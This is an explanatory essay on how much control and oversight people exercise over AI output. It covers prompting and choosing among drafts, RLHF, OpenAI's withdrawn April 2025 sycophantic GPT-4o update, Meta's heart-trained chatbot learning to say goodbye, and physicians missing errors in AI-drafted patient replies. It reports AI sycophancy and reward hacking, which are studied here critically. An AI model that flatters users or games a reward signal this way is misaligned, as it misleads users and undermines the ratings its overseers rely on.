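A person can lack control even when entropy is low. Some image generators return nearly the same picture every time if the user fixes the number that starts the random process. The prompt and that number then determine the picture almost completely, but the user still has not chosen the cat's breed. The Copyright Office itself says that what matters is the degree of control, not whether the outcome is predictable. It considers Jackson Pollock the author of his splattered canvases even though he could not control where all the paint landed. The unrequested hand is therefore stronger evidence for the Office's conclusion than the second, very different cat.

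Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose to measure the person's share of one particular text. They first calculate how surprising the text would be if the model had no prompt, I(y) = −log p(y). Then they calculate how surprising it is with the prompt, I(y|x) = −log p(y|x). The difference is the information that the input and the text share, and the human contribution φ is that difference as a fraction of the total:

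φ = I(x;y) / I(y) = (I(y) − I(y|x)) / I(y).

Suppose the late-parcel notice has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ without a prompt, and so a surprise of 100 bits. Three invented prompts for it might then score as follows.

| What the clerk gives the model | Surprise that remains | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a message about a late parcel | 70 bits | 30% |
| The same, with the date, the tone and the order of points | 40 bits | 60% |
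| Her own draft, with a request to fix the punctuation | 5 bits | 95% |

Xie and colleagues tested the measure on news articles, poems and abstracts of papers and patents. They gave models a complete text to polish, a summary, a title or (except for poems) just a subject, and the measured contribution fell in that order. They also asked people which case in each of 1,500 pairs contained more human contribution. The researchers used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 10 percentage points, which excluded the closest calls. People agreed with the measure 95.93 per cent of the time, and most disagreements came from pairs less than 20 points apart. Because the inputs ranged from a whole article to a three-word subject, counting their words might have matched people's judgments nearly as well.

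In real conversations with ChatGPT, one request to edit a text scored 92.86 per cent and one request for creative writing scored 16.14 per cent. The researchers did not have access to ChatGPT's probabilities, so they calculated these scores with another model, Llama-3. A different substitute model would give somewhat different scores.

The measure cannot replace the Office's test. If someone asks for the full text of the Gettysburg Address and the model reproduces it almost every time, I(y|x) is close to zero and φ is close to 100 per cent, although Lincoln wrote every word. The request identifies the speech without expressing any of it. The basic formula also counts only what a person puts in before the text appears, so it would leave out most of Shupe's edits. Xie and colleagues warn that the measure should be used cautiously for copyright, and say that contributing information is different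 from creativity or authorship.

### Following many instructions at once

A detailed prompt gives control only if the model follows it. Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best model included 68 per cent and left out about 160. The models also tended to do better on instructions earlier in the list.

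Newer models probably do better, and hardly anyone gives 500 instructions for one text. A few keywords ticked for a headline, as in Ding and colleagues' study, are much easier for a model to include. But even a model that follows each instruction 99 per cent of the time will, if its failures are independent, follow all of 20 instructions in only about 82 per cent of texts and all of 100 in about 37 per cent. An instruction to include a word is also among the easiest to check, because a computer can search for the word. A reader has to judge whether a notice is friendly or includes everything the customer needs to know.

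### Authors who check nothing

Prompting is a strong way to steer, since a few words can change everything the model writes next, but it doesn't check the result. The clerk who puts 21 May in her prompt has to read the notice to find out whether it contains that date. If she typed the wrong date, her measured contribution will be about as high as if she had typed the right one. She could also supply the carrier's record and instruct the model to compare the date with it. That may prevent some errors, but somebody still has to check whether it worked.

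Authorship is therefore poor evidence of oversight. A manager who writes a whole letter from memory and asks a model to tidy the grammar is its author, even if half the figures are wrong and he never looked them up. The European rule on AI-written news depends instead on whether a person reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The clerk who compares an AI-written notice with the carrier's record and changes 12 May to 21 May has done what the customer needed, but the correction gives her no copyright because a delivery date is a fact.

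## Choosing among suggestions, and how much a choice can convey

A person can tell a model a great deal in a prompt, but has to think of what to write. Choosing among suggestions takes less effort, and many people prefer it when they can do both. In *Choice Over Control*, Dang, Goller and colleagues (2023) asked 129 people to write five short texts each, spending about five minutes on each. Some topics called for a story, such as one about aliens abducting a film star, and others for an argument.

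Participants wrote one text without AI. For the other four, they could press a key to see how the model would continue from the cursor. Two versions of the editor offered a single suggestion and two offered a list of three. In one version of each kind, writers could also type an instruction in a small box. The model was text-davinci-edit-001, a version of GPT-3 that takes a text and a separate instruction. Writers could always ignore the suggestions or change them afterwards.

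Participants asked for suggestions 3,097 times. They accepted one 74 per cent of the time when they saw three, and 55 per cent of the time when they saw one. The instruction box raised acceptance of single suggestions from 45 to 65 per cent, but did not raise it when there were three to choose from. People typed an instruction in only about a fifth of the requests where they could. Instructions averaged two and a half words and were most often a keyword or two, such as "school" or "funny".

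### Why people preferred choosing

In their final comments, 75 people preferred several suggestions and 23 preferred one, while 21 favored the instruction box and 24 opposed it. Nobody directly compared choosing with instructing, because these comments compare three suggestions with one, and having the box with not having it. The better evidence for the paper's title is that people left the box empty four times out of five, although it opened whenever they asked for a suggestion.

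Participants most often liked having several suggestions because one was more likely to fit. Dang and colleagues also point to the interface design principle that people find it easier to recognize something suitable than to come up with it. Writing an instruction also interrupts the writer, who has to turn from the story to the software. One participant found that thinking of an instruction was often as hard as writing the sentence. People may also have chosen suggestions simply because they were good enough, or because they wanted to finish a paid task quickly.

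The preference may be weaker today. Participants used each feature for only ten minutes, and many people have since had years of practice at instructing chatbots. Better models also follow instructions more closely, so writing an instruction is more likely to be worth the effort.

In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions* (2021), which studied emails, people also accepted more suggestions when they saw several at once, and they changed them less. But more people said three suggestions were "just right" (62 per cent) than said so of six (44 per cent).

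Neither result shows that people chose well. Dang and colleagues used a program to count spelling and grammar mistakes, but they relied on participants to notice factual errors, and participants noticed almost none. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes a design better suited to studying mistakes, in which students decide which of eight suggestions to adopt, some of them deliberately flawed. It also points out that most commercial writing tools let people accept a whole batch of suggestions at once, without deciding on each one.

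Dang's participants felt less in control with one suggestion than with three. Yet Draxler and colleagues had found that people who chose one of three postcards felt no more in control than people who were given one. This may be because Draxler's participants chose only once and could not change a word, whereas Dang's asked for suggestions about six times per text and wrote much of it themselves. In *Give Me a Choice* (2024), a study of decisions rather than writing, people felt less autonomous when an AI left them one possible action than when it left two, four or six. A second option may therefore make people feel much more in control even if it adds little actual control.

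### How much one choice can say

The amount of information a choice can convey limits the actual control it gives. Picking one of n candidates conveys at most log₂ n bits, which is 1.58 bits for three. Naming one of the 31 days in May takes up to 4.95 bits. A clerk who wants the late-parcel notice to say 21 May therefore cannot communicate that date by picking one of three notices, unless the model happens to have written it. A single keyword chosen from 1,000 equally likely words would convey about 10 bits, six times as much as her pick.

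The clerk's choice among three notices conveys the maximum of 1.58 bits only if she is equally likely to pick each one. People tend to favour whatever comes first. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that this preference was much stronger among people choosing from a list than among most language models. If the clerk picks the first notice 70 per cent of the time, the second 20 per cent and the third 10 per cent, her choice conveys 1.16 bits, and some of that reflects the order of the notices rather than what she wants.

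Designers sometimes encourage this habit. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends listing the most likely option first and, where it makes sense, selecting it by default so that people need not read the rest. This saves time, but people then miss a comparison that might have exposed a mistake. It also recommends offering diverse options, which is better for oversight because choosing among three nearly identical notices has almost no effect on what the final notice says.

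Researchers disagree about how similar a model's candidates are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that even different models often write very similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same prompt score as similar partly because they share a subject and a format. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the similarity threshold used in the earlier paper.

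They did find heavy repetition in one case. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river. Three of those 750 answers picked at random would all make that comparison about half the time (0.805³ ≈ 0.52). But time was among the least diverse of their twelve topics, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. A person can therefore get more out of choosing by first asking for varied candidates.

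### How far choosing shifts the output

Bits measure what somebody could learn from the clerk's click, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far choosing changes the texts that customers receive. Suppose the clerk could rank every notice the model might write from worst to best, and let u be the share that a given notice ranks above. For a single draft, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n drafts ranks below a given notice only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Each notice is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to be sent as it would be without a choice.

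With three candidates, a notice that beats 90 per cent of the others becomes 2.43 times as likely, and one in the middle becomes 0.75 times as likely. No notice can become more than three times as likely. The divergence is the average natural logarithm of this multiplier, taken over the notices she ends up sending:

D = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

A divergence of zero would mean that choosing had changed nothing. For three candidates, the formula gives 0.43. If the model wrote the right date in 1 per cent of notices, a prompt that made it always write the right date, and changed nothing else, would produce a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. Choosing from three candidates would raise the share of notices with the right date to at most 2.97 per cent.

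Many papers had used this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper limit, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same limit in a different way. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same text twice, but it can be far too high when there are few possible texts. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Choosing the best of three samples yields the better output 87.5 per cent of the time, and the divergence is 0.32, while the formula gives 0.43. However many samples there are, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, because choosing can at most make the better output certain.

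### How much better the best candidate is

A small shift can still be useful. If the quality of candidates follows a normal distribution, the best of three is on average 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, standard deviations above the mean. It also beats a fresh fourth draft up to 75 per cent of the time, because each of the four is equally likely to be the best.

These figures assume that the person always recognizes the best candidate. Suppose instead that her scores correlate at 0.5 with true quality. A notice she scores one standard deviation above average is then, on average, only half a standard deviation above average in true quality, so her expected gain also halves, to 0.42.

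| Candidates | Most a choice can convey (bits) | Largest divergence | Average gain, perfect judge (standard deviations) | Average gain, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

Somebody whose judgments have a correlation of 0.5 with quality therefore gains less from reading ten notices than a perfect judge gains from reading three. Improving the person's judgment, for example by showing the carrier's record next to the notices, may be more useful than adding notices. The correlation also depends on what counts as quality. A clerk who picks the warmest notice may choose very well for tone, but she gains no accuracy if warmth is unrelated to it. She could even lose accuracy if the warmest notices also make the most reassuring promises about delivery.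 Poor judgment may also be why writers who only chose headlines did no better in the rankings than those who wrote alone.

The benefit of having several answers to choose from can depend heavily on who or what makes the choice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, so a Colombian lawyer could in principle have picked it out nearly every time. The models' most common answer was right only 84.3 per cent of the time, less often than the best single model, which was right 90.5 per cent of the time.

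### Mistakes that all the candidates share

The vote did badly because the models made the same mistakes. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Shared mistakes also limit people who choose among AI suggestions.

Suppose each of the three notices has a 20 per cent chance of giving the wrong date. If the errors are independent, all three are wrong only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³). In another 48 per cent of cases, some are wrong and some are right, so the clerk can see that the dates differ and look up the parcel. But if the errors have a common cause, such as a wrong date in the prompt, all three are wrong 20 per cent of the time and the dates never differ, so having three notices doesn't help her catch the error.

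Real errors are probably a mixture of shared and independent ones. If a common cause makes all three notices wrong 10 per cent of the time, and independent slips bring each notice's total risk up to 20 per cent, all three are wrong 10.1 per cent of the time. Generating more candidates would bring that figure down towards 10 per cent, but no lower.

Even with a correct prompt, a model can keep making the same mistake. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models factual questions and sampled 15 further answers whenever the first was wrong. Sometimes all 15 repeated the error. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. For one Llama model, a method that detects errors by looking for disagreement scored 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46 on the consistent ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

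Many newer models reason before they answer, which makes errors rarer but more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two models with reasoning on and off. Across all the tests, the share of problems that the models got wrong in more than half of their attempts fell from 37 to 14 per cent with reasoning on. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance that two of the smaller model's wrong answers matched rose from 38 to 51 per cent. A person choosing among a reasoning model's answers will therefore see fewer mistakes, but is less likely to notice one by comparing the answers.

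The evidence is mixed on whether using candidates from different companies' models solves this problem. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6 per cent of one model's consistent errors were also consistent errors for a larger model from another company. But in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models agreed more often.

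The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues also included questions that the second model got right. A second model is useful mainly because it is often right where the first is wrong. If both are wrong, their agreement can make the mistake more convincing.

Some people treat agreement among answers as a sign of accuracy. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people either one or ten answers from GPT-4 to the same question. The number of answers had no significant effect on the trust people reported in questionnaires, but one participant said the overlap among ten answers "makes me feel like it's pretty reliable", and another said disagreement would lower their trust.

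One of the questions was a puzzle about which of three people has an elder brother. In a set of ten answers printed in the paper, eight begin by naming Keira, although the puzzle says that she is the eldest in her family. The other two begin with the right answer, Clarissa. Following the majority would give the wrong answer, but someone who noticed the disagreement and reread the puzzle could work out the right one. Comparing candidates is useful for checking when it leads people to reread the source. The clerk still needs to check the carrier's record even if her three notices agree.

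### Correcting and steering by choice

Choosing cannot correct anything, because it leaves every candidate unchanged. The clerk can avoid a wrong date only if at least one candidate does not contain it. The clerk also has to accept a notice whole, and the one with the right date may have the worst apology. Dang and colleagues' participants could fix such problems because they were also typing, and they reported less manual editing with three suggestions than with one.

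Choosing a suggestion steers the text that follows a little, because the model continues from text that includes it, but people seemed to steer more with their own words. When participants could see only one suggestion at a time, they wrote about one and a half more words of a sentence before asking for it, which gave the model more to go on. One participant described setting up sentences so that the story could go in different directions, depending on the suggestion.

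A clerk who picks a finished notice lacks even this influence, because the model has no more sentences to write. Like an edit, her choice affects later notices only if the company uses it to train or adjust the model.

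## Rating answers, and the ChatGPT update OpenAI withdrew in 2025

Companies train language models on people's choices and ratings. Picking the better of two answers conveys at most one bit of information, so a company learns very little from a single rating. But it can use millions of ratings to change what its model writes for everyone.

### How ratings become a reward

The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People read two answers to the same prompt and say which one they prefer. The company then trains a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts these preferences. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

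P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(A)−r(B))).

Two answers with the same score each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins 88 per cent.

Suppose raters compare two notices about the late parcel. One is warm but gives the wrong date, 12 May, and the other is curt but gives the right one. The raters cannot see the carrier's record, and three out of four prefer the warm notice. To match that split, the reward model has to score the warm notice ln 3, or about 1.1 points, higher. From many comparisons like this one, it will learn to reward warmth. It cannot learn that the date should match the record, because the raters' preferences did not depend on that. It will then score unrated notices the same way.

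In the last step, the company trains the language model to write answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the way it wrote before. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the ideal result, in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the company trains. If the two notices were equally likely before training, the warm one becomes three times as likely as the curt one when β is 1, and 27 times when β is 3.

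### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, describes how OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed the model's memory of users and included fresher data.

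Before release, the update got generally good results on OpenAI's standard test sets and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. But some of the experienced staff who try out each model by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

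Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when the truth would serve them better. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in human evaluators "to look preferable, rather than actually improving the responses". OpenAI's rules discouraged sycophancy and its staff had discussed the risk for a while, but the company had no specific test for it before release. A few testers were uneasy about the update, but OpenAI gave more weight to its good metrics and released it.

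OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see, partly from user feedback, that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the company itself gives the model, to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

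In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its account of 2 May was more cautious, saying that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. OpenAI believed these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. Neither account gives the weights of the signals or results for a version without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much those ratings contributed.

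A small example with invented scores shows how this can happen. An accurate answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

accurate: 1.0(1 − w) + 0.4w = 1.0 − 0.6w
flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

They are equal when w = 0.4/0.9, or about 44 per cent. The last two columns show how often the model would give the flattering answer after training if both answers were equally likely before.

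| Weight of user ratings | Accurate answer | Flattering answer | Flattering after light training (β = 5) | Flattering after hard training (β = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 12% | under 1% |
| 30% | 0.82 | 0.69 | 34% | 7% |
| 40% | 0.76 | 0.72 | 45% | 31% |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 56% | 73% |
| 60% | 0.64 | 0.78 | 67% | 94% |

The accurate answer always scores higher on the main signal, but the flattering answer wins overall once user ratings carry more than 44 per cent of the weight. The table also shows why testing changes one at a time can mislead. If user ratings start with a weight of 30 per cent and two changes each add ten percentage points, the accurate answer stays ahead after either change alone but falls behind after both.

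OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to testing by hand and, in some cases, let volunteers try a version early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

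### Hearts for Meta's chatbot

Meta has published the kind of figures missing from OpenAI's accounts. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that people can attach to an answer from Meta's chatbot, which users do for about one answer in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart, then used it to train versions of the language model Llama. They gave hearts a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. They tried each version on about a million prompts from real users.

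| Weight of hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the models learned to end conversations. They asked about half as many follow-up questions, and one answered a user's greeting by wishing them a wonderful day and saying goodbye. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing more of what the score was supposed to measure.

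The surplus of goodbyes is easy to notice, but the reward model had a more serious weakness. Han and colleagues acknowledge that it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Users gave hearts to factual answers only when they believed those answers were correct. The 28 per cent increase was also small in absolute terms, from 1 heart per 1,000 answers to 1.28. The model was changed for everybody so that the few people who react at all would be pleased slightly more often.

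### Do people rate flattery higher?

Several experiments suggest that they do, up to a point. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report two experiments on personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one, 804 people imagined being the person in a Reddit dispute whom the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. They read an AI answer that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

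In both experiments, people who got approval rated the quality of the answers about 9 per cent higher, or roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. They also rated their likelihood of using the model again 13 per cent higher. After the live conversations, they considered themselves more in the right and were less willing to make amends. They mentioned the chatbot's objectivity about as often as people who got disapproval, so many apparently did not recognise the flattery.

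The live comparison was somewhat biased against the critical chatbot. The researchers had chosen conflicts because they were ambiguous, but had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have had good reason to give some of its answers low ratings. The Reddit disputes are better evidence, since the forum's readers had at least found the person at fault.

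Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used a more reasonable critic, a version of GPT-5.4-mini instructed to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. They compared it with a gently supportive version, one that agreed with users even at the expense of the facts, and one with no special instructions. All four did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions. But after a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9 per cent of the time, while the version without special instructions was right 59.6 per cent of the time and the most agreeable one 8.7 per cent.

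Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of these versions. They rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the version without instructions. For trust, the ratings were 3.73 and 4.26. They also rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful than any other, although it was instructed to be respectful.

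These people did not knowingly prefer errors, because the policy questions had no right answers and Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on other tasks. The experiment also cannot show whether people disliked the disagreement itself or its tone. That distinction may matter little for training, however, because a company that trained on these ratings would move away from the version that best held on to correct answers, whatever the raters' reasons.

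Rewarding a pleasant tone has its own risks. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* gives its main finding in its title. The study asked warm and original models the same questions with and without a user's mistaken belief, to separate errors caused by the belief from errors the models would have made anyway.

There is also evidence that adding flattery eventually stops improving users' ratings. Neither of Naveed and Fain's two agreeable versions scored significantly higher than the version without instructions, which already agreed with users a great deal. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested answers ranging from critical to extremely flattering. Perceived warmth generally peaked in the middle of that range, where answers affirmed the user but kept some balance, and in most conditions it fell as the flattery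 became heavier. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), some participants lost trust in an assistant they compared to a "yes man", while others took its agreement as genuine support for their ideas, especially when its tone was neutral.

People therefore seem to give flattery lower ratings when they recognise it. Training on their ratings should remove the most obvious flattery and leave the kind that passes for an honest opinion. The withdrawn update's flattery may have been more obvious than that, which would explain why complaints came so quickly once everyone had it.

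### What reward models learn from raters

Reward models do not always learn raters' preference for agreement. Shapira and colleagues tested several public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by adding "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The corrections scored higher on average on most questions, but the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 per cent. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of several candidates, agreement became more common on that 30 to 40 per cent as the number of candidates grew, and less common on the rest.

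Raters can prefer flattery in most comparisons without producing this effect. Suppose people compare ten flattering answers with one honest answer. Nine of the flattering answers each win 60 per cent of their comparisons, which puts them 0.41 points above the honest answer. The tenth wins only 1 per cent, perhaps because it is absurd, and so scores 4.6 points below. The flattering answers win 54 per cent of the comparisons overall, but their average score is 0.09 points lower than the honest answer's. An error that nearly every rater rejects can therefore outweigh a mild preference for flattery, but only if the raters recognise the error.

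Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they may hold a mistaken belief and will reward a model for sharing it. They did not test this. If they are right, a thumbs-up button is a particularly risky source of training data, since the people who press it are rating answers to their own questions.

Training on ratings can also make wrong answers more convincing to raters, because raters reward a wrong answer as much as a correct one when they don't notice the error.

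### Why companies still use ratings, and how to help raters

Ratings remain useful because they capture preferences that nobody can write down. The clerk may know which of two apologies sounds sincere without being able to state a rule. Ratings are also cheap to collect in large numbers. OpenAI said in 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and no company could hire enough experts to read all the answers they receive.

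Han and colleagues argue that experts who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of ordinary users. Their reward model predicted fairly well what users would like. Its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts across ten versions of Meta's chatbot. People who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later, although this does not show that the answers were good for them.

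Written criteria can help raters notice what they would otherwise overlook. A company could give raters the carrier's record and ask them to mark each notice's date and tone separately, instead of asking which notice is better. It then has to keep the marks separate, or a charming tone can still make up for a wrong date. Han and colleagues suggest training a model to get more hearts only where its helpfulness score is already high, rather than adding the two scores together. In the earlier example, a minimum of 0.8 on the main signal would rule out the flattering answer however much weight user ratings had.

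A second experiment by Naveed and Fain shows that people's ratings can differ from marks based on written criteria. Another 198 people wrote two emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them after feedback from one of the same four versions. An AI grader then marked the final emails by the written criteria of an English exam, without information about which version had given the feedback. The marks did not differ significantly between versions. The version that people had liked least in the policy discussions apparently gave no worse writing advice, though the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

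Criteria only cover faults that somebody anticipated, and they only help if somebody applies them. OpenAI did not apply criteria for sycophancy in its release tests.

AI critiques are more flexible. Before the rater decides, another model could point out that the notice gives 12 May and the carrier's record 21 May. The rater then has one specific claim to check instead of a whole text. But a critic that resembles the writer may miss the same errors, and a rater who accepts its remarks without checking them shows the same automation bias toward the critique. Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason to take some of the feedback from explicit rules or AI models instead of from human raters, which would avoid the raters' biases. The rules and models can also have faults.

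Expert knowledge also helps, though physicians have missed errors in AI drafts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that more than 170 mental health experts helped with an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025. OpenAI reports that the update led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer answers that fell short of its standards for people in distress. An ordinary user in distress is poorly equipped to rate answers that way, and may well prefer an answer that an expert would reject.

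Simply warning people seems to do less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested such labels by asking people how far they trusted a flattering chatbot, whether they felt in the right and whether they meant to apologise. The result, given in the title, suggests that a label might lead people to rate flattery lower while still believing it.

On some subjects, such as relationships and spirituality, raters have almost nothing to check an answer against. When people describe a quarrel, they usually give the model only one side. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9 per cent of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality, according to figures that Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in May 2026.

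### Who gets the benefit of a rating

A rating steers future models for everyone who uses them, including people who would have rated the same answer differently, but it doesn't change the answer that was rated.

When OpenAI withdrew its update, the new system prompt and the restored model likewise changed only later answers. Someone whom ChatGPT had encouraged on the Saturday to send an angry message still had the advice on the screen, and might already have sent the message.

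Raters can only penalise faults they see, and the person best placed to see a fault may never get to rate. The clerk who reads a warm, fluent notice about a parcel will probably give it a thumbs up. The customer who waits at home on 12 May finds out that the notice was wrong but can't rate it, because the rating button is on the clerk's screen.

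## Doctors who check and edit replies drafted by AI

Doctors are better placed to check a draft than the clerk with her parcel notice, because they know the subject, have the patient's record on the screen, and answer for what they send. Many now spend part of each day checking AI-drafted replies to messages that patients send through a portal, a secure website or app connected to the hospital's records. Biro and Ratwani write in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* that primary care physicians receive almost 50 messages a day. More than 100 health systems use AI to help with this correspondence, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

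*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how doctors post-edit AI drafts in a large Dutch academic hospital. When a patient writes, software assigns the message to one of four categories, such as medication or test results. It then gives GPT-4 a prompt for that category, along with the message and parts of the patient's record, such as age, allergies and current medicines. The doctor sees the message and the draft together and can start from the draft or from a blank reply. The software does not let the doctor send the draft straight to the patient, which gives the doctor a chance to catch errors but does not ensure that they will.

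### Four faulty drafts among eighteen

Biro, Ratwani and their colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. In a simulation, each physician received 18 patient messages with AI drafts, edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" them.

Four of the drafts contained errors. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third didn't convey how urgent a possible blood clot was. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in response to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment.

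PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that each error got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and epocrates gives the range as 13 to 15. On average, a physician let through two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. Only one physician fixed all four, and five dealt with the possible ketoacidosis.

For each faulty draft, seven to nine of the physicians (35 to 45 per cent) sent it unchanged, and at least four others edited it but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as evidence of checking would have counted the edited replies as checked.

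Even so, 19 of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 90 per cent said they trusted them, 75 per cent thought them safe to use and 70 per cent thought them accurate. These opinions are weak evidence of the drafts' accuracy, because a physician who had caught one error in 18 drafts had good reason to think the other 17 were fine.

Biro and Ratwani suggest automation bias and confirmation bias, in which people read a draft as agreeing with what they already think. They also suggest functional fixedness, in which a plausible diagnosis in the draft makes it harder to think of a less likely one, and complacency, which grows as a system becomes more reliable. All are plausible, but the experiment did not vary anything that would separate them. The results also count only what the physicians changed. Some may have seen the typo and decided that the patient would understand anyway, though this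 is less likely to explain why they left the blood clot error.

Faulty drafts made up 22 per cent of the total, and real drafts have had comparable problems, at least with older models. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* reports that 58 per cent of GPT-4's replies were acceptable without editing, and that 7 per cent would have been unsafe if left unedited.

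### Would they have done better without a draft?

The experiment had no group of physicians who wrote their own replies, so it cannot show that the drafts caused the errors. Doctors writing without a draft can also give outdated vaccine advice or mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a name to the missing quantity. Excess escapes, written δ, are the probability of an error in the finished work with AI minus the probability without it:

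δ = Pr(error with AI) − Pr(error without AI).

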